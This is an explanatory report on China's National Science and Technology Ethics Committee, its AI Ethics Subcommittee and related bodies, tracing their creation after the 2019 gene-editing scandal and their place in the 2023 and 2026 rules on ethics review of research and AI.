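# China's National Science and Technology Ethics Committee: its leaders and its work on AI ethics

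## Two national committees created in 2019

The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (国家科技伦理委员会, the National Ethics Committee for short) is China's top-level committee on the ethics of research. It covers all of science and technology, from animal experiments and gene editing to artificial intelligence. The Communist Party leadership approved the plan to create it in July 2019, months after a Chinese scientist announced that he had edited the genes of two babies. It began as a coordinating body of the State Council, China's cabinet, and since 2023 has been an expert committee under a Party commission.

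The last part of the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee's Chinese name, 委员会, can mean either "committee" or "commission". The state newspaper China Daily wrote "committee" from the start, while translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) prefer "Commission", for instance in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*. A more serious problem is confusion with the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, the AI Governance Expert Committee for short), which the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) set up in March 2019 and which has published its own ethics documents. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, has two separate entries for this second body's Chinese name in its database of AI policies.

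*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI (2025)*, a comparison of AI governance in the European Union and other jurisdictions, confuses the two committees. It places the AI Governance Expert Committee under the State Council, at the top of AI policy, with ministry representatives among its members. The National Ethics Committee was the one under the State Council at the time. The AI Governance Expert Committee answered to a single ministry, and none of its seven founding members came from a government department.

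### The gene-editing scandal and the decision of July 2019

He Jiankui claimed in 2018 that he had made two babies immune to HIV by altering their genes. A court gave him a three-year prison term in 2019, along with a fine of 3 million yuan (about $412,000), for offences that included forging ethics approval documents, according to Asia News Network's *Trial guidelines unveiled to tighten management of sci-tech ethics review*.

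Accounts of the approval differ. Jia said at a forum of Chinese scholars, written up in *Research ethics* (Jia, 2020), that the review board of a Shenzhen hospital had approved the work and that its members apparently lacked the necessary knowledge of genome editing. If He instead forged the papers, nobody above the hospital was in a position to notice. Either version reflects badly on the system of the time. *Responsible governance of human germline genome editing in China* traces the weakness to the rules, under which a researcher needed approval only from the ethics board of his or her own institution to run a gene-editing trial.

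The ministries had also divided responsibility for ethics rules among themselves. Zhai Xiaomei, a bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, told the forum that some rules belonged to MOST and others to the education or health ministry, and that gaps between them left some projects without oversight. Qiu Renzong, a bioethicist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said that detailed rules on research with human subjects already existed but the authorities did not enforce them effectively. He added that some policymakers had thought that strict ethics would slow Chinese science and that loose rules could help it get ahead of countries with stricter ones.

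In May 2019, Zhai, Qiu and two colleagues published a comment on the case in *Nature*, which the Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy (2019) excerpted. They treated the scandal as an opportunity to overhaul the governance of Chinese science. Proposals for a national body were already circulating. That March, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Recommendation for Establishing a National Bioethics Commission* (2019) reported that an academy task force under Lin Qishui had recommended one. Lin's group had the life sciences in mind, but the leadership later created a committee with a much wider remit, which brought AI within its scope.

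The Central Comprehensively Deepening Reforms Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs, approved the plan for the ethics committee at its ninth meeting, on 24 July 2019. China Daily's *习近平主持召开中央全面深化改革委员会第九次会议* (2019), a bilingual version of the official news report, lists the plan first among eleven documents approved at the meeting, ahead of papers on intellectual property, traditional medicine and a culture park for the Great Wall. The report has one sentence on research ethics, which calls for better rules, sounder governance mechanisms and stronger supervision. It does not specify the committee's membership or powers.

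A week later, China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会* (2019), a short explainer on the new term, added that the committee would promote a more comprehensive and coordinated system of governance. It also acknowledged that China lacked a rigorous mechanism for supervising research ethics. Details were still missing in late August, when China Daily's *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech* (2019) reported what specialists expected of the committee.

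Those expectations differed. Zhai spoke of unified supervision from the top and compared the new body with national committees in the United States and Britain. Qiu expected something closer to an adviser, which would find loopholes and recommend punishments. Symons reported in *China vows research oversight after gene-editing scandal* that Qiu's model was Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Duan Weiwen, a philosopher of technology at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, went further, telling Jia's forum that the committee should itself evaluate the most advanced research because local hospitals could not. The leadership had already approved the committee, but Duan said that its exact function and jurisdiction were "still under discussion", even though the selection of members was nearly complete.

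### What a coordinating body can do

China has parallel Party and government hierarchies, and the Party's is senior. Party commissions such as Xi's reform commission decide the direction of policy. The State Council runs the government, and the ministries under it, including MOST and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), write detailed rules and enforce them. Much government work involves several ministries, and the State Council has a special class of committee for it, the "deliberation and coordination body" (议事协调机构).

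The National Ethics Committee belonged to this class until the 2023 reform, according to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows China's legislature. Such a body organises work that involves several agencies. It generally may not exercise administrative powers in its own name, so its member agencies must carry out its decisions, each within its own field. On this model, the committee could agree on a rule but would need a ministry to issue it and punish violators.

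In February 2023, for example, the National Health Commission's *关于印发涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法的通知* (2023) put into force new rules on the ethics review of life-science and medical research with human participants. Its opening lines state that the National Ethics Committee had deliberated on the rules and passed them, and that the State Council had then consented. The committee is not among the signatories, which are the health commission, the education ministry, MOST and the administration for traditional medicine.

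### The AI Governance Expert Committee

MOST could create its own committee on AI without a decision by Xi's commission. The State Council had published a national plan for AI development in 2017, with MOST in the lead, and the ministry set up the AI Governance Expert Committee as part of that work. Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019) reported that Li Meng, a vice-minister, listed the committee among the ministry's own measures in an October 2019 speech. The committee's job was to study policy recommendations and look for areas of international cooperation, according to its chairman, Xue Lan, a scholar of public policy and dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University.

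New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the full membership at the start:

- Xue Lan, Tsinghua University (chair)
- Li Renhan, Shanghai University
- Huang Tiejun, Peking University
- Gao Qiqi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Zhou Bowen, JD.com, an online retailer
- Yin Qi, Megvii, a company known for face recognition

Five of the seven were academics and two came from industry. Xue also belonged to a third, similarly named body, the New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee of 2017. According to a member whom CSET cites, its task was to give the government strategic advice on AI, particularly on building up the industry.

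The AI Governance Expert Committee published its first document on 17 June 2019, five weeks before the Party approved the National Ethics Committee. The *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* has eight short paragraphs, on harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, security and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and "agile governance", meaning rules that officials keep adjusting as the technology changes. Most of the paragraphs are general, but the one on security is a little more definite, stating that AI systems should gradually become auditable, traceable and open to supervision. Under the last principle, researchers should keep studying the risks that more advanced AI might bring.

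The principles are not binding. A year later, Xue told Yicai Global that more AI companies had published internal policies based on them (*China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*). As chairman, Xue was assessing his own committee's work, and the policies alone do not show whether the companies changed what they built.

The committee's second document goes into more detail. The *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* of 25 September 2021, whose full text appears in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), begin with six basic requirements:

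1. advance human well-being;
2. promote fairness and justice;
3. protect privacy and security;
4. ensure that AI is controllable and trustworthy;
5. strengthen responsibility;
6. improve ethical literacy.

Under the fourth, which is the most substantive, people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to end an interaction with an AI system or halt the system at any time, so that AI always remains under human control.

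The norms then set out eighteen specific requirements, one per article. Five are for those who manage AI policy, four for researchers and developers, four for suppliers and five for users. Developers should review their own work, refrain from AI research that violates ethics, and strengthen ethics review when they collect data and design algorithms. Suppliers should tell customers when a product uses AI and what its limits are, and should prepare for emergencies. Under Article 23, the AI Governance Expert Committee issues the norms, interprets them and guides their implementation. The National Ethics Committee has no part in them. The norms contain no penalties. Companies, universities and government departments may use them as a basis for more specific rules.

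It is unclear whether the AI Governance Expert Committee is still active. In 2026, Xue was still described as its head. Fudan University's July profile, *Xue Lan* (2026), calls him its director, and *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, an issue of the China newsletter Pekingnology, calls him its chair. But old titles can stay in biographies long after a committee has stopped meeting, and this committee's last known document is the *Ethical Norms* of 2021.

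The two committees overlap on AI but differ in almost everything else. The National Ethics Committee has subcommittees for the life sciences, medicine and AI, and *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* argues that each has such a broad field that it needs smaller working groups to draft guidelines. The AI Ethics Subcommittee (人工智能伦理分委员会) writes guidance on questions that the older committee had already touched on, and Zeng Yi has served on both bodies.

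| | National Ethics Committee | AI Governance Expert Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Founder | Party leadership, which approved the plan on 24 July 2019 | MOST, March 2019 |
| Superior body | State Council until 2023, then the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission | MOST |
| Scope | All science and technology, with subcommittees for life sciences, medicine and AI | AI only |
| Known leader | No name in the 2019 announcement | Xue Lan, chair since 2019 |
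| Main documents | Medical ethics review rules of February 2023 (passed by the committee, issued by four departments); guidelines of the AI Ethics Subcommittee | *Governance Principles* (June 2019); *Ethical Norms* (September 2021) |

### The 2022 Opinions

In March 2022, the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council jointly issued a policy document on the ethics of science and technology, the 2022 Opinions, available in English as CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). The 2022 Opinions officially addressed the question Duan had left open about the National Ethics Committee's function, making the committee responsible for "guiding, coordinating, and promoting" the construction of a national system of ethics governance. This wording suits a coordinating body and does not imply a power to approve or forbid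 research.

In July 2021, MOST published an earlier draft for comment, which CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) translates. The draft used the same three verbs but also described the committee as the "highest advisory, review, regulatory, and organizational coordination body" in its field. The final text omits that phrase without explanation. One plausible reason is that "review" and "regulatory" implied powers that a State Council coordinating body does not normally have and that the ministries already held.

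The committee did gain one concrete task between the draft and the final text. The draft vaguely mentioned studying a list of research activities with high ethical risk, without specifying who would do so. The final text requires the National Ethics Committee to draw up the list, and anyone who wants to carry out a listed activity has to register. Both versions also require local authorities and the departments in charge of each industry to report regularly to the committee and accept its supervision.

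MOST continued to handle the day-to-day work of the committee's secretariat. This is a strong position, since a secretariat usually prepares the meetings and papers of a committee whose members have other jobs. The committee's member institutions were responsible for writing norms, overseeing reviews and teaching ethics, each within its own remit.

Universities, institutes, hospitals and companies have primary responsibility for the ethics of their research, and any that work in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up a review committee. Research on humans or laboratory animals needs the committee's approval, whereas the draft had required approval only where the ethical risk was high. An organisation too small to have its own committee must commission another organisation's. Institutions must also investigate violations first, but a higher department steps in when the institution or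 its head is under suspicion. Penalties range from an order to stop the work to the recovery of funds and a temporary ban on publicly funded research, although the draft had allowed permanent bans.

First-line review thus stayed at the level where it had failed in the He Jiankui case. As a new safeguard, outside experts would check the reviews of high-risk projects. Duan had wanted the National Ethics Committee to judge such research itself, but the 2022 Opinions made local authorities and industry departments responsible for setting up these expert reviews. The following year, MOST and nine other bodies set out detailed procedures for the scheme in rules that CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews*.

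## Who has led and staffed the committee and its AI subcommittee

No known public source names a chair of the National Ethics Committee, either for its period under the State Council (2019 to March 2023) or since. The chair of the AI Ethics Subcommittee and the vice-chairs of both bodies are also unknown. Only a few ordinary members can be identified, mostly from biographies that mention the post.

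The chair in the first period may have been the science minister or the vice-premier responsible for science, but this is a weak guess without a document that names the chair. Officials of that rank often head the State Council's coordinating bodies, and MOST ran this committee's secretariat, though a ministry can run the secretariat of a committee that someone else chairs. The guess is even weaker for the period since March 2023, because a scientist could just as well chair an expert committee.

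The AI Governance Expert Committee, another Chinese committee in this field, has been more open, and the names of its chair and its six other members were public from the start. Party bodies are more secretive, and the commission that now stands above the National Ethics Committee had existed for more than a year before the public learned who headed it.

The committee's start date is also uncertain. Caixin Global's *How China is sharpening ethics rules for scientific research* (2023) dates the announcement to less than a year after the gene-editing scandal, which fits the Party's approval of the plan in July 2019. *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology* puts the founding in 2020. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher on the AI Ethics Subcommittee, also dates his seat to 2020 in *Advisory and Working Groups*, a list of his posts on the website of BrainCog, his brain-inspired AI project.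 Most likely the leadership approved the committee in 2019 and the first appointments followed in 2020.

In 2021, the legislature wrote the committee into the revised Law on the Advancement of Science and Technology, less than two years before the Party changed the committee's status.

### The reform of March 2023

China announced a large reorganisation of the Party and government during its legislature's annual session in March 2023. The plan created the Central Science and Technology Commission, a Party body that deliberates on the country's science strategy and resolves the most important scientific problems. The commission also chooses major national research projects, deploys the national laboratories and coordinates the joint development of civilian and military technology. The plan does not list ethics among the commission's functions.

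The plan abolished several older groups, including the leading groups for national laboratories and for long-term science planning. The National Ethics Committee remained, but it changed from a coordinating body of the State Council to an academic and professional expert committee under the new commission. The plan gave central bodies until the end of 2023 to complete such changes.

Whether this was a promotion is debatable, but on paper the committee lost more than it gained. It now works under a Party commission that outranks the ministries, so its advice may reach the leadership more directly. However, it no longer has a coordinating body's influence over its member agencies. It can still supply knowledge and draft guidance, but the commission and the ministries have the authority to act on them.

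The reform also makes it harder to say who the members are. The 2022 Opinions referred to the committee's "member institutions", which suggests that ministries and other agencies held seats and filled them with officials. An expert committee normally consists of individuals, and it is not known whether the officials kept their seats in 2023 or were replaced by academics. Zeng apparently stayed on the AI Ethics Subcommittee through the reform, since a list that includes an appointment from 2024 gives Zeng's seat a start date of 2020 and no end date.

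### The officials above the committee

Ding Xuexiang heads the Central Science and Technology Commission. He is China's executive vice-premier and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party. His appointment became public only in June 2024, fifteen months after the commission was created, when the state news agency Xinhua reported that he had addressed a science conference in Beijing as the commission's head.

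Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, took the appointment as a sign that Xi Jinping was delegating more power. Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics at the Asia Society Policy Institute, thought it suggested that Xi felt more secure than in his first two terms. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, took over the Party commission for cyberspace from Xi, and this too became public only in 2024. Because senior Party posts have gone unannounced for so long, it is less surprising that the ethics committee's chair has not been named, and the omission is weak evidence that the post is empty or unimportant.

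Ding is also responsible for science in the State Council, so the committee's move from the government to the Party put it under a commission whose head oversees science policy in both. The practical change may therefore have been smaller than the formal one. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding stressed the need for international cooperation on AI safety. But there is no evidence that he holds a post in the National Ethics Committee or takes part in its meetings.

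The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) does the commission's office work. Yin Hejun is the minister and heads the ministry's Party leading group, according to *Leadership*, the ministry's undated list of its nine senior figures. None of the nine is listed with a title in the National Ethics Committee, but a list this brief would probably leave that out. Yin is not formally the committee's superior, and his ministry's influence comes from its secretarial work for the commission and the committee.

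The January 2025 report is the latest source with a firm date that names Ding as head of the commission, and Yin's listing is undated, so either of them could have left their post by the end of 2026.

### The known members

Three members of the subcommittees are known by name, two of them on the AI Ethics Subcommittee.

| Member | Subcommittee | Field | Date of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | AI | Brain-inspired AI; AI ethics and safety | Member since 2020; listed in 2024 or later |
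| Gong Ke | AI | Engineering organisations; AI strategy | August 2025 |
| Wang Guoyu | Medicine | Philosophy and the ethics of technology | 2024 or later |

Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. RAI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists his interests as including AI modelled on the brain and mind, the ethics and governance of AI, and its use for sustainable development. He is the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and directs a Beijing laboratory for safe AI and "superalignment", which means keeping AI systems far more capable than humans in line with human intentions. He has also advised the United Nations, UNESCO and the World Health Organization on AI. The committee therefore has at least one member who knows the international debate and works on the more distant risks of AI.

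The same biography calls Zeng a "board member" of the AI Ethics Subcommittee. This is probably just a translation of 委员, the usual Chinese word for a committee member, rather than a sign of a leadership role. The biography also calls him a "board member" of the AI Governance Expert Committee, where the founding list shows him as one of six ordinary members under Xue Lan.

Three weeks after MOST released ethical guidance on self-driving technology, *Navigating Ethical Course of Driving Automation* (Wang, 2025) quoted Gong explaining it and identified him as a member of the AI Ethics Subcommittee. The article appeared in Science and Technology Daily, whose president sits in the ministry's Party leading group. Gong's comments are closer to an official explanation than to an outsider's assessment.

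In early 2021 Gong was president of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations and executive director of a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, according to *认识及应对新兴技术带来的伦理问题* (2021), a forum discussion on emerging technologies printed in the journal 科技导报. Xue Lan was on the same panel. So few people advise the Chinese government on AI ethics that the same names recur across its committees and conferences, which makes the committees easier to confuse.

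Wang Guoyu is a professor of philosophy at Fudan University in Shanghai. Fudan University's *Wang Guoyu* lists her as a member of the Medical Ethics Subcommittee of the "National Ethics Committee". This loose English name almost certainly refers to the committee of 2019, which has a subcommittee of that name. That subcommittee and the Life Sciences Ethics Subcommittee have jointly released guidelines on human genome editing, on organoids (small lab-grown tissues that resemble organs) and on research that mixes human and animal cells. Wang also chairs the national steering committee for professional degrees in applied ethics. She has no documented role in the work on AI.

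The three people listed here are an AI researcher, a leader of engineering organisations and a philosopher. They are a reasonable mix, but they may not represent the full membership. The size of the bodies they come from is unknown, and these three are known because they have detailed biographies in English or because a newspaper quoted them. None is a lawyer, company representative or serving official, but an official or executive on the committee would have less reason to publicise their membership.

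The gap matters most for industry, because the AI Ethics Subcommittee's guidance applies to companies' products. The AI Governance Expert Committee's founding list showed which companies had a seat, but outsiders cannot tell whether any company has one on the subcommittee. They also cannot judge whether the subcommittee has enough people for its broad field. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions* recommended that China set up smaller working groups, as well as provincial and city ethics committees to train and assess the review committees of local institutions.

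### Similarly named bodies

Several people prominent in Chinese research ethics hold posts in the bodies below, which are all separate from the National Ethics Committee, though the posts look in English like posts in that committee.

| Body | Parent organisation | Known office-holder |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence | The association, a learned society | Chen Xiaoping, who led it |
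| Panel on information technology and AI | Ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi, chair since 2021 |
| Expert Committee on Medical Science Ethics | National Health Commission | Zhai Xiaomei, deputy director in 2019 |
| MIIT's ethics committee | MIIT | None known |
| National ethics society | China Association for Science and Technology | Mei Hong, first president, since November 2026 |

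Zeng's case is the most confusing because he belongs to the AI Ethics Subcommittee and also chairs an AI panel of a different science ethics committee. That panel belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which has its own ethics committee, according to the academy. BrainCog apparently lists this chairmanship twice, under different English names. Zeng also chairs the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence's committee on "mind computation", while Chen led the association's ethics committee.

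In August 2019, China Daily identified Zhai, the bioethicist who welcomed the plan for unified supervision that year, as deputy director of the National Health Commission's expert committee. *Xiaomei Zhai*, a biography from the American foundation Sunnylands, calls her deputy director of the "National Medical Ethics Committee", which could also be mistaken for the National Ethics Committee or its medical subcommittee. It is the health commission's body, and holding office there does not by itself make someone a member of the National Ethics Committee.

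The national ethics society (中国科技伦理学会), which held its founding meeting at Fudan University on 27 November 2026, is the newest source of confusion. Xinhua's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) reported that a 2022 directive, which is the Opinions, had called for a "national ethics body". That phrase could suggest that China had no such body until now. But Xinhua's Chinese report of the same day quotes the original passage, which calls for a learned society by name, to strengthen the academic side of ethics governance.

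The society is a voluntary, non-profit association of researchers and institutions. The China Association for Science and Technology, the umbrella organisation of the country's scientific societies, supervises it, and Fudan hosts its secretariat. These two organisations also jointly run the institute of technology ethics that Wang Guoyu directs. Mei, the society's president, is a computer scientist at Peking University. According to Liu's (2026) report from the meeting, *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理*, Mei said that the society would study ethics norms and guidelines, help to develop standards, advise decision-makers and train specialists. Some of this overlaps with the National Ethics Committee's work, but the society has no official authority over research.

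Jiang Xiaojuan, a governance scholar at the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who helped unveil the society's plaque, told the conference that research ethics in China lacked action rather than consensus. She said that technology was changing faster than the rules, and that ethical principles were hard to apply because they had no concrete standards of measurement. She wanted markets, civil society and citizens to share the work of governance, with the government enforcing the most important prohibitions.

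## The committee's part in the 2023 rules on ethics review

The Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial), or the 2023 Measures, are the general rules on how Chinese universities, hospitals, research institutes and companies check the ethics of their own research. MOST and nine other bodies, including MIIT and the military's science and technology committee, issued them on 7 September 2023, and they took effect on 1 December. Only one of their 56 articles, Article 40, names the National Ethics Committee.

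Article 40 makes MOST responsible for guiding ethics oversight across the country. On important matters of oversight, MOST "should listen to the professional and academic advice and opinions" of the committee, in CSET's translation. The committee therefore only advises MOST, which does not have to follow the advice. The committee does not approve projects or supervise the bodies that do. The article does not define which matters are important, so the ministry has considerable freedom to decide when to ask for advice.

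The other articles assign the work to other bodies. MOST publishes the list of high-risk activities, runs the national registration platform and interprets the rules, while provincial authorities and the ministries in charge of each industry supervise reviews in their own fields. The 2022 Opinions had given the committee more tasks, including drawing up the high-risk list. The 2023 Measures cite the Opinions as a basis and do not cancel that task. The committee may therefore have written the list that MOST publishes, but the Measures do not confirm this.

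### The draft and the approvals

The committee did not appear in the draft that MOST published for comment in April 2023. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, has an English version, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The draft's article on supervision began with the provinces and industry ministries. The final version adds two sentences before that, one on MOST's overall responsibility and one on the committee's advice.

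The committee gained its role during the revision. The draft came out only weeks after the Party reform that made the committee an academic and professional expert body, and the new sentence on its advice uses the same two adjectives, "academic" and "professional". The drafters were probably bringing the text into line with the reform rather than giving the committee new powers.

Another change loosened the rules. Under the draft, a ministry's special rules for its own field took precedence over the general ones only if they were at least as strict. In the final version, they need only conform to the "spirit" of the Measures.

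The committee had played a larger part in the National Health Commission's medical rules of February 2023, which it passed with the State Council's consent. The Ministry of Science and Technology's notice for the 2023 Measures, issued seven months later, recorded the Central Science and Technology Commission's agreement but did not mention the National Ethics Committee or the State Council.

The March reform, which came between the two documents, is the most likely reason for the difference. The committee may have discussed the 2023 Measures in private before the commission agreed to them, but the notice does not record this. Even with the medical rules in February, the committee's part ended with the approval. The articles of those rules do not name it and leave supervision to the health and education authorities, with technical support from medical ethics expert committees that the health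 authorities set up.

### How an ordinary review works

The 2023 Measures cover research on laboratory animals and on people, including research that uses people's biological samples or personal data. They also cover work that involves neither but may create ethical risks for health, the environment, public order or sustainable development. An AI project can come under the rules because it uses personal data or because the finished system might create such risks.

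An organisation must set up an ethics review committee if its research in the life sciences, medicine or AI touches on ethically sensitive areas. The Measures do not define "sensitive", which leaves a company some room to decide that it needs no committee. A committee must have at least seven members, including scientists from the field, specialists in ethics and law, people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. Members serve terms of up to five years and can be reappointed. If an organisation's committee is not competent to do the review, the organisation must commission another organisation's committee. Researchers with no employer must also commission an organisation's committee.

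A project's leader first assesses its risks, using a method set by the review committee. If the project falls within the rules, the leader applies for review with a research plan, an emergency plan, details of funding and conflicts of interest, and evidence of where any samples or data came from. The review committee normally meets to discuss the application, with at least five members present, and has 30 days to decide. It can approve the project, approve it with changes, ask for a revised version or reject it. An applicant who disagrees can appeal only to the same committee.

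The committee must judge whether the project has scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks. For work with data and algorithms, it also checks that data handling is lawful and secure, that an emergency plan exists, and that the system's design and use are fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. The April draft had a shorter version of this test, which lacked the final text's protection of users' rights.

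Under the 2023 Measures, a decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present, whereas the medical rules require more than half of all members. For a committee of seven, both rules require at least four votes. A committee of fifteen needs eight votes under the medical rules but only four under the 2023 Measures if just five members attend, so a small group can decide for a large committee. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考*, a 2024 commentary by Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin in Chinese Medical Ethics, welcomed the change from the medical rules as more practical for new committees and small institutions outside medicine.

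After approval, the committee must check on the project at least every 12 months and can suspend or stop it. Two members can review a project whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, but the case goes to a full meeting if they give a negative opinion or disagree with each other. In a public emergency, the review should take no more than 72 hours.

### The high-risk list

Some activities need a second review by outside experts, the expert re-review. The list attached to the 2023 Measures has seven entries. Four concern biology and medicine: creating new species, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, altering the genes of human germ cells or early embryos in basic research, and treating neurological and mental illness with invasive brain-computer interfaces. The other three concern AI:

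- systems that merge humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or steer social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or personal health.

The April draft already included all three AI entries. They cover research and development, so a review can come long before a product reaches the public. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter issue from late 2023, called this unusual among Chinese AI rules and added that the entry on autonomous systems could cover a broad category of AI. The list has no threshold for computing power or general capability, so it covers a powerful model only if the model's function or use fits an entry.

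### An example: an autonomous safety system

Suppose a private company is developing software that can shut down a chemical plant's reactor without waiting for an operator. A wrong decision could injure workers, so the project appears to fit the entry on highly autonomous systems. Under the 2023 Measures, it would go through the following stages.

| Stage | Who acts | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
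| Application | The project's leader | Risk assessment, research plan and emergency plan |
| Classification | The company's review committee | Decides whether the project is on the list |
| First review | The company's review committee | Two-thirds of members present; normally within 30 days |
| Expert re-review | A panel set up by the province or the industry ministry | At least five experts; two-thirds of the whole panel; normally within 30 days |
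| Final decision | The company's review committee | Based on the panel's opinion |
| Registration | The company, on MOST's platform | Within 30 days of approval |
| Follow-up | The company's review committee | At least every six months |

The process is weakest at the classification stage, because the Measures do not define a "high degree of autonomy". The company might argue that its system is less autonomous than it looks because an operator can override it. If the company's own committee agrees, the project receives only an ordinary review, and no outside panel sees it unless someone complains or an authority intervenes.

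If the project goes to a panel, nobody from the company's committee may take part in the re-review. The panel checks whether the committee's first opinion complied with the law and whether its risk assessment was reasonable, taking into account the needs of technological development. The panel can question the researchers but does not have to repeat the whole review. The company's committee formally makes the final decision, but a refusal by the panel should still block the project, because carrying out a listed activity that has not passed re-review is a violation.

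The National Ethics Committee has no task at any of these stages. It could have influence only from outside the case, through the wording of the list, a guideline that the reviewers consult, or advice to MOST on a general problem exposed by the project. A province could invite a committee member onto the panel, but that person would serve as an individual expert.

### Separate rules for AI

In August 2025, MIIT published draft ethics review rules that cover only AI, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). MIIT and nine other departments adopted the final version, the 2026 AI Measures, on 20 March 2026. MIIT announced it two weeks later, as reported in Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). Neither the draft nor the final text names the National Ethics Committee.

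The notice accompanying the final rules, reproduced in GMT8 Press' *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments* (2026), does not record approval by the committee or the Central Science and Technology Commission, unlike both notices of 2023. This does not prove that nobody consulted the two bodies.

| | Medical rules, February 2023 | 2023 Measures | 2026 AI Measures |
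|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded approval | National Ethics Committee, then State Council | Central Science and Technology Commission | None beyond the issuing departments |
| First-named issuing department | National Health Commission | MOST | MIIT |
| National Ethics Committee in the articles | Not named | Advises MOST | Not named |

MOST still guides ethics oversight for science as a whole and runs the registration platform. MIIT, working with other departments, is responsible for the governance of AI ethics, coordinates emergency reviews and interprets the new rules. The two ministries and other departments jointly publish the list of AI activities that need re-review, whereas MOST alone published the 2023 list. The three AI entries have not changed.

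The committee keeps an indirect link to these rules because the 2023 Measures, which require MOST to hear its advice, still apply to anything that the 2026 AI Measures do not cover. The 2026 rules place no similar duty on MIIT. The only ministry that the review rules require to hear the committee's advice is therefore MOST, which no longer has the main responsibility for AI ethics.

In its official explanation of April 2026, MIIT describes the 2023 Measures as the general foundation and the 2026 AI Measures as an adaptation to AI. Wei Yiming, an industry specialist quoted in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), likewise called the new rules an "extension, refinement and improvement" of the existing framework. The new rules follow the 2023 procedure closely. Their main additions are more detailed questions for reviewers and a new type of institution, the ethics review and service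 centre.

Reviewers now consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Under controllability, they ask whether a system can handle extreme situations and whether users can intervene in its basic operation. Under fairness, they consider "algorithmic exploitation", a term critics in China use for software that puts excessive pressure on workers such as delivery drivers.

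The draft required applicants to assess the risks from the intended use, misuse and abuse of their technology, but the final text refers only to the technology's expected applications. A review committee can still ask about misuse, but applicants have no explicit duty to assess it.

The service centres are for organisations that have no review committee or whose committee cannot do the work. The company in the example could send its first review to a centre, and the province could delegate the re-review to one. The final rules prohibit one centre from doing both reviews for the same project, a safeguard the draft lacked. If the company belonged to the central government, it would apply to the relevant ministry for re-review instead of the province.

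The 2023 Measures waive re-review where the state already controls an activity, for example through administrative approval, and includes ethics in the conditions. The 2026 AI Measures explicitly extend this exemption to registration and filing under the rules on synthetic media, recommendation algorithms and generative AI. MIIT's reason is to reduce the burden on companies. How much protection is lost depends on how carefully officials examine ethics when a company files its algorithm, and the Measures set no standard for that.

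Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with a full translation, describes the result as a "quasi-administrative approval process". That term fits projects on the list, which an official panel has to examine. It fits ordinary projects less well, because their approval comes from the company's own committee or a centre it has commissioned.

### Enforcement

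The 2023 Measures list violations, such as forging an approval document or starting a project without review, but set no fines of their own. They leave the penalties to other laws and to the authority with jurisdiction. The 2026 AI Measures also refer to the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, which gives regulators a wider choice of penalties for AI.

Soon after the 2023 Measures came out, Concordia AI wrote that their importance would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced them. The most detailed criticism is by Zhou and colleagues, who wrote that most institutes and companies working on AI and other new technologies had not set up a review committee, and that some knew of the requirement and avoided it. They added that many existing committees rubber-stamped applications because researchers faced tight funding deadlines. The commentary draws on earlier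 studies, not a new survey. It also appeared only months after the rules took effect, so it is better evidence of the conditions the rules had to change than of their results.

Zhou and colleagues also doubted that the authorities would find the projects on the high-risk list, because researchers have reasons not to report them and institutions may overlook them or report them late. They warned that different panels could reach different verdicts on similar projects because the panels had little experience and no common standard. In preparation, however, Sichuan was recruiting a pool of ethics experts, and Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu had begun similar work.

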